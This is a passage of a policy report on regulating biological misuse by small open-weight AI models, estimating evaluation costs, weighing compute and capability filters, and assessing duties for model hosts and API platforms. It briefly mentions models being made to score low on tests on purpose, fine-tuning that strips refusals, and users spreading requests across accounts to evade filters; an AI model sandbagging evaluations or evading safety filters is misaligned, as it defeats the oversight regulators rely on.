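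The report cites the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products as a precedent for testing the product itself. A biological capability trigger doesn't yet have the advantages of the lead limit. Laboratories agree on how to measure lead, a test is cheap, and a toy's lead content doesn't increase the way an AI model's capabilities can when its owner modifies some software.

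### A capability trigger in federal policy

The federal government already has a rule based on what AI models can do, but it concerns hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute or revenue threshold and doesn't mention biology.

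The official therefore has wide discretion, though the process is based on tests. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that this may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Classified tests are hard to leak or to train for, but a startup can't read the threshold to check whether its model crosses it.

For now, this matters little to startups, because the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. A secret threshold would be much harder to defend in a biological misuse law with fines, because a company could break the law without being able to find out that the law applied to it.

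### What a biological evaluation would cost

Prices for biological evaluations are hard to find, but published descriptions of the work allow a rough estimate. The cheapest part is running written tests automatically. Reflection used four with 503 questions in total, ran each question three times and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer:

503 × 3 × 65,536 ≈ 99 million tokens

At $10 per million tokens, that is less than $1,000. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would add $8,000.

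The Nova Premier review suggests what the next stage might cost. Three experts scored each of 120 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, for a total of 360 reviews. If writing and checking each prompt takes two hours and each review takes 20 minutes, the total is 360 hours, or $54,000 at $150 an hour. The paper calls this review a "limited exploratory analysis", so it is closer to a minimum than to a thorough evaluation.

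An open-weight developer should also try to bring out abilities that its model hides or could gain with further training. The table assumes 500 hours of engineering and $50,000 of computing for this, far less than a determined attacker with millions of dollars could spend.

| Part of the evaluation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Automated written tests | $9,000 |
| Expert review | $54,000 |
| Fine-tuning and other elicitation | $100,000 |
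| Total | $163,000 |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it excludes any laboratory trial, which would cost far more. The trial with 153 novices offered each one 156 hours in the laboratory. Paying participants $25 an hour for full attendance would cost about $600,000, before equipment and staff.

At the prices used earlier, a $163,000 evaluation costs about 0.1 percent as much as a training run of 10^26 operations, 1.2 percent as much at 10^25 and 12 percent as much at 10^24. At 10^23, it costs more than the training run. A startup that spends $20,000 fine-tuning an existing model for medical records would pay eight times as much for the evaluation as for the training.

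Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* therefore reasonably predicts that compulsory testing of every new model would be "a death knell for many startups". It gives no cost figure, and rich startups could clearly afford the tests. Thinking Machines, a young developer, has done such testing voluntarily. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of its Inkling models, testing by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. But most startups have far fewer resources than Thinking Machines.

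There also aren't enough testers. Evaluating the 5,000 or so open models in Puri's data would cost about $800 million and take 1.8 million hours of specialists' time, roughly a year's work for 1,000 people. Sharing results among similar models would reduce this a lot, and Anthropic suggests letting a developer cover a broad category of models with a single analysis. But Anthropic also concedes, in its policy framework for governments, that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

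### Filtering by compute

A two-stage design uses an easily applied filter to identify which models need a full evaluation, then bases the duties on the results. Heim and Koessler's "initial filter" works this way, and Transformer's essay defends compute thresholds on the same basis. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers about compute thresholds, but suggests that combining compute with evaluation results may work better than using either alone.

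The main attraction for startups is that crossing the threshold would cost them much less, which also makes a lower threshold easier to justify. If exceeding 10^24 operations immediately required only a $9,000 set of automated tests, the tests would add about 0.6 percent to the price of a run that size. All four open-weight models with compute estimates given earlier, from gpt-oss-120b to Beam, exceed 10^24, as does the distilled model in the earlier example.

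The essay's approach is outdated in one respect. It assumed that dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared, so regulators could keep raising the threshold as each generation of models proved safe. It set aside what to do when those capabilities spread to smaller models, which is the pressing question now that OpenAI treats some of its models as High.

A lower compute filter would also have to drop often as training methods improve. Ansari reports other ways to stay under a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

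### Filtering by similarity to a known model

A law could instead require a full evaluation of any model that performs about as well as a named reference model, whatever its training compute. An essay in Transformer says some versions of SB 1047 covered models with capabilities similar to those of models at the compute threshold, and calls this "a bit of a fudge" but an acceptable one. METR (2025) uses a similar comparison in the August version of an example safety framework for companies, which applies a security duty only to models at least as capable as some available open-weight model.

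For biological misuse, models should be compared with a fixed reference model, such as the first one that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. A model that matched the reference would then need an evaluation even if it was two years behind the leaders, which the EU's moving standard would not require.

General tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning would compare models fairly well, and they would add almost no cost because developers already run them to advertise their models. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. A startup whose model scored far below the reference could file those results and do nothing more.

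This filter would miss a model that is good at biology but mediocre at everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores, and suggests separate thresholds for particular risks. A model trained heavily on specialist biology would need a biological test whatever its general scores. Biological sequence models would need a different kind of assessment, since most can't answer written questions.

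### Filtering with a cheap biological test

A short automated biology test measures the relevant ability more directly than training compute does. Puri proposes a similar approach for small models, using benchmarks for harmful abilities to decide which ones need a longer review. The November version of METR's example framework (METR, 2025) also separates "lighter-touch" evaluations from full ones and specifies the points in development that trigger each.

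The savings depend on how accurate the cheap test is. If 20 of 1,000 new models need a full evaluation, a test that finds 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest sends 18 + 49 = 67 models to the next stage. The other two models that need a full evaluation don't get one. Running the cheap test on all 1,000 costs $9 million, and the remaining work on the 67 costs about $10 million. Fully evaluating all 1,000 would cost $163 million.

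These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. To measure them, a government would have to give the full evaluation to a random sample of models that had passed the cheap test. These checks would also discourage developers from making their models score low on purpose.

The filters can also be combined. A startup could first compare its model's general test scores with the reference model's, and take the biology test only if the scores were close or it had trained the model on specialist biology. Most companies that fine-tune a small model for customer service would not need the biology test. A government body such as CAISI could run that test, which would keep the questions private and spare small firms the $9,000 cost. In the example above, paying for both stages would cost the government body about $19 million.

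Even if public money paid for testing, a startup whose open-weight model failed the full evaluation would have to reduce the risk or withhold the weights at its own expense, however little revenue it had. Reflection and Z.ai, which California's current thresholds exempt from the state's heavier duties, would be among the first developers that had to test their models under such a law.

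## Should model hosts and API platforms carry the duties instead?

Model hosts and API platforms could carry some of the duties, but they can't fully replace the developer. An API platform runs models on its own computers for customers, so it can see each request and block dangerous ones. A model host stores models for download, so it can check a model before it spreads but can't see what people do with it afterwards. Both could cover models far below the compute thresholds. But startups could still end up with the duty, because the easiest way for a host to comply is to pass it back to whoever uploads the model.

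### Three routes from a startup to a user

Suppose a startup trains a small open-weight model that turns out to be good at biology. It opens an account with a host and uploads the weights with a model card, a page that describes the model and its intended uses. The host can estimate the number of parameters from the size of the files (at two bytes each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes). But the files don't show how many tokens the startup trained the model on, so the host has to ask for the training compute.

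The host could refuse to publish the model without that figure or a biological test result, or it could run a test itself. Hugging Face, the largest general host, already checks models for security. Its partner Protect AI scans them for malicious code, and users see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A biological check would be harder because someone has to run the model and test its answers.

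The host can also control who downloads the model. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) report that Hugging Face limited Meta's Llama 2 to people whose email addresses were on an approved list. For other restricted models, users had to give contact details, but nobody verified them. Gorwa and Veale suggest this may be "friction theatre" instead of real protection. Even proper identity checks wouldn't reveal what a person plans to do. After an earlier dispute over a model trained on hateful posts, Hugging Face employees wrote that they couldn't find a way to guarantee the model would be used only for research.

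If the startup offers its model through an API platform instead, users never receive the weights. The platform can filter biological requests, keep records, suspend customers and report incidents. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of a model as it runs, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. A platform can use the same filter for hundreds of models, so a startup doesn't have to build its own. The filter stays in place even if fine-tuning removes a model's trained refusals, because the platform runs it separately.

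Ansari's ratings are based on the assumption that the platform cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. A more capable user might spread requests across many accounts. The filters also hinder legitimate biotech startups, as LatchBio's refusal results showed.

A platform may also fail to act on what it can see. Hugging Face lets people run models in a web browser through a feature called Spaces. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company about a test by the watchdog AI Forensics. In that test, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily altered a photograph of a clothed woman to make her appear undressed.

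The third route, private copying, has no intermediary to regulate. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a host for image models, announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised to save the models and put them on Hugging Face. A host can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint.

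### European and American law

The EU's AI Act gives hosts no clear role. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) conclude in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that the Act "barely contemplates" platforms that offer many companies' models. A host isn't obviously a "distributor", because that role mainly concerns complete AI systems, not models. The label "provider" would also fit badly, since a host can't document training it didn't do. They also think it would be strange to treat a pure repository like Hugging Face the same way as a commercial platform. Amazon and Microsoft, which run such platforms, supported the project, though CERRE says they aren't responsible for its contents.

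The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies to hosts, but its main provisions cover only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a site for sharing software, claimed 11 to 12 million in August 2023, about a quarter of the threshold. Hugging Face has 18 million developers worldwide, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), so it is probably below the threshold too. It hopes to reach 100 million, and could cross the threshold if nearly half of them were active in the EU.

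Smaller hosts still have to enforce their own terms proportionately. They can also become liable for illegal content if they know about a specific item and don't remove it quickly. This rule doesn't help much with biology, since answering virology questions well doesn't make a model illegal. Gorwa and Veale note that British counterterrorism law goes further by covering information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. They think a language model that could restate the gist of a terrorist manual would probably fall under that law.

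In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects hosts from liability for most of what their users post. The three state laws on AI apply to developers, so a company that only hosts other people's models has no duties under them.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. The rule wasn't final when President Biden left office a year later, and its present status is unclear. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks are based on an order he signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalize them.

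Even a final rule would do little about small models. It concerns foreign customers, and someone who rents a chip for a few hours to run a downloaded model isn't doing a large training run. Ansari points out that identity checks work better for a few big customers who book long training runs than for an API service, which may receive huge numbers of small requests from automated programs. Monitoring each request would also intrude more on users' privacy.

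### Australia's duty on hosts

Australia already imposes a duty on model hosts, though it covers child sexual exploitation and terrorist material, not biological weapons. The standard took effect in December 2024 and applies to any "model distribution platform", meaning a service that lets users upload models and whose purposes include making models available.

GitHub objected to this classification in emails published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). It said its service wasn't designed for models, since it blocks ordinary files above 100 mebibytes and limits files in its large-file system to between 2 and 5 gibibytes. It also argued that it couldn't detect misuse of models it didn't run. The regulator replied that distributing models only had to be one purpose of the service, and that users could upload a model in several files. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two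 bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and would have to be split. A protein model with 150 million parameters needs only 0.3 gigabytes and would fit in one file, so a biological duty that covered only specialist hosts would be easy to avoid.

Hosts in Australia must have suitable terms of use, respond to complaints and act when they learn that someone has used a model to produce the prohibited material. After pressure from the regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders. If Hugging Face doesn't enforce them, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

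The new terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, require users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that anyone could use their upload to generate the two kinds of material. If a biological duty worked the same way, a startup exempt from SB 53 would have to take appropriate steps against biological misuse before publishing any model, regardless of the model's training compute or the startup's revenue. The startup might have to pay for the test even though the host would have the legal duty.

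According to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024), Australia also dropped three duties it had proposed for hosts, after feedback that some obligations were disproportionate and infeasible. The three duties covered safety staffing, developing safety technology and reviewing the service's design. A second code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), covers other material, such as pornography, and doesn't require hosts to assess risk. A duty to test every model for biological ability would be much more demanding than either set of rules.

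### What hosts already forbid

Hugging Face's policy of August 2023 restricted content that "promotes high-risk activities", including weapons development. A model fine-tuned and advertised for making weapons would clearly break this rule. The rule probably wouldn't cover a general model that is good at virology, because such a model doesn't promote anything. A newer clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), lets the company moderate other types of content as machine learning develops. The company could use this clause to act on a model's biological ability, but the clause doesn't specify for startups how much ability would be too much.

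Enforcement has been patchy even for obvious violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models with explicit filenames for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although Hugging Face's policy forbids such models. A filename is unlikely to reveal dangerous biological ability, so a host that missed these models would almost certainly miss a biologically dangerous one unless it ran tests.

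Cloud catalogues can control more because they choose their models and often run them. GitHub told the Australian regulator that its catalogue, GitHub Models, offered a small selection, accepted no uploads from users and had content filters that nobody could turn off. If a catalogue like this accepted a startup's model, the startup would get those filters without building them, but the catalogue might not accept it.

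Some developers of biological models restrict use through their terms. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using its services for work on biological weapons or to "identify or reconstruct sequences of concern". Biohub can enforce this fairly well when people use a model on its computers, but it has little chance of noticing a violation by someone with a private copy. Read literally, the policy could also stop a company from using the service to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which is a safety measure.

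### Who would pay for the tests

A few platforms could pay costs that thousands of startups can't afford. Meyers and colleagues count over 130 models in Google's Model Garden and more than 1,700 in Microsoft's Azure catalogue. At the prices estimated earlier, Google could give all 130 a full biological evaluation for about $21 million, and Microsoft could run the $9,000 set of automated tests on all 1,700 for about $15 million. Each model would need only one evaluation, however many customers used it.

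Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so running the same automated tests on all of them would cost $27 billion, about twice the price Nvidia has agreed to pay for the company. It hosted just over 300,000 in August 2023 and has since added an average of about 2,400 a day. Many of these are probably copies or slight modifications, and Hugging Face could use file sizes and general test scores to choose which to examine. Testing five a day would cost about $16 million a year, or less than a dollar for each of its 18 million developers.

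The host could instead charge $9,000 to anyone whose model needed a test. A big company could afford this much more easily than a student or a new startup, who might not publish the model or might use another host. Legislators who want to stop hosts from passing on the cost would have to ban such fees or pay for the tests with public money.

After a model's release, platforms could also pass on information about serious incidents, critical vulnerabilities and updates, as Meyers and colleagues suggest. The AI Act doesn't require the provider of a model without systemic risk and the companies that build on it to share this information with each other. If a startup found that its model gave dangerous biological help, a host with download records could warn everyone who had downloaded it. But the host couldn't make them delete it, and the warning would also reveal to malicious users what the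 model could do.

### Excessive removal and foreign hosts

A host usually earns little from a free research model but could face a large penalty for leaving a dangerous one online. Suppose a law allowed a fine as high as Australia's A$49.5 million, and a host thought it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying it in full. The expected cost would be A$4,950, probably more than the host earns from a small laboratory's model. Removing the model would be cheaper than investigating it, even if the model was lawful and useful for vaccine research.

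Hosts have also enforced their rules unevenly. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that Hugging Face took down models that imitated Xi singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Gorwa and Veale propose that any future rules for model marketplaces include standards for complaints, due process and transparency. For biology, legislators could also protect a host from penalties if it had run an approved test and the model had passed. That would reduce the incentive to remove models just because their descriptions mention viruses.

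Foreign hosts are harder to regulate. China has banned Hugging Face, so people there already have a reason to use other services, and Chinese companies develop some of the best open-weight models. If American hosts refused one of these models, its developer could publish it elsewhere, and Americans could still download it. Governments can pressure payment companies or internet providers that serve a foreign host. The Civitai case shows that payment companies can make a commercial host change its rules, but a free service that doesn't depend on them would have less reason to change.

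### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A duty on hosts might protect the biggest platforms from competition, as critics expect compute-based duties to protect the biggest developers. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The purchase hadn't closed by late October, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control over one of the main distribution channels for AI models, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

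Nvidia also develops models and has shared more than 500 of them on Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. If the law made hosts decide which models were safe enough to publish, Nvidia would be judging its own models and those of its competitors. It could delay a rival's model for weeks by asking for another biological test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was acting out of caution or self-interest. Nvidia could also run the tests more cheaply than a smaller host because it has so many chips of its own, so a strict duty might drive uploaders to Nvidia, which regulators were already worried about.

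Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, and he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). This suggests that the two companies understand the concern. But the reported promises cover access and hardware, not who would decide a disputed safety test.

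Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the decision to someone else. If CAISI ran the tests, as suggested earlier for small firms, the host would only have to check that a model had a valid result before publishing it. Hosts of every size could use the same result, so a small host wouldn't need its own biologists. This would protect competition better than relying on Nvidia's promises, although the government would have to pay for the tests and finish them quickly.

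### Every host, or only large ones?

The table compares a duty on every host with duties that apply only to hosts above a certain size, using two different thresholds. It uses Australia's definition of a host, which covers only services that let other people upload models. The threshold of 1 million users is only an example, and the one in the last column comes from the Digital Services Act.

| Service | Every host | More than 1 million users | At least 45 million monthly EU users |
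|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| GitHub | Covered, on the regulator's view | Covered, on the regulator's view | Not covered, on its 2023 figures |
| New marketplace with 200,000 users | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| University archive with 500 users | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud catalogue that accepts no uploads | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
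| Startup offering its own weights on its website | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The universal duty would be hard on small hosts. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023 and raised $5 million that year. If staff and tests for a biological duty cost $500,000 a year, they would have used a tenth of that money in one year. The people running a university archive couldn't justify the expense, so they would probably close the archive or move its models to Hugging Face. The duty would also be hard to enforce against peer-to-peer networks, which may have no company in charge.

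A duty only on large hosts would spare small ones, but a developer whose model failed a test on Hugging Face could then upload it to a smaller site. Fewer people might find it there, which would reduce casual misuse but do much less to stop a determined person, who needs only a link.

Which models or hosts a threshold covers depends on what it measures as much as on where it is set. Meyers and colleagues suggest user numbers as an alternative to the compute threshold for models, partly because user numbers are easier to measure and harder to manipulate. For hosts, a threshold of 10,000 stored models would cover Hugging Face but miss Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. A revenue threshold would cover Google and Microsoft. It would cover Hugging Face only if the company's own revenue was high enough, or possibly once Nvidia's revenue was counted too.

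Setting a download threshold for testing each model would work badly for biology. If testing began at 10,000 downloads, the host would learn that a model was dangerous only after those downloads. Testing has to happen before release to prevent this, so the law would need to select models by what the host knows at upload, such as their size and general test scores.

Dividing the duties therefore seems better than choosing one design for all of them. The law could require every host to answer complaints, keep basic records and remove a model when an authority shows that it is dangerous, which even a small service could manage. Only large hosts would have to check new models for a biological test result. API platforms would need their own rules about filters and incident reports, because Australia's definition leaves out platforms that accept no uploads.

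Both designs would still leave out the startup with its own download page. Legislators could cover it by dropping the requirement that other people upload models, but then every developer that released its own weights would count as a host. Unless the law also set a minimum size, the duties would again apply to the startups that the compute thresholds exempt.
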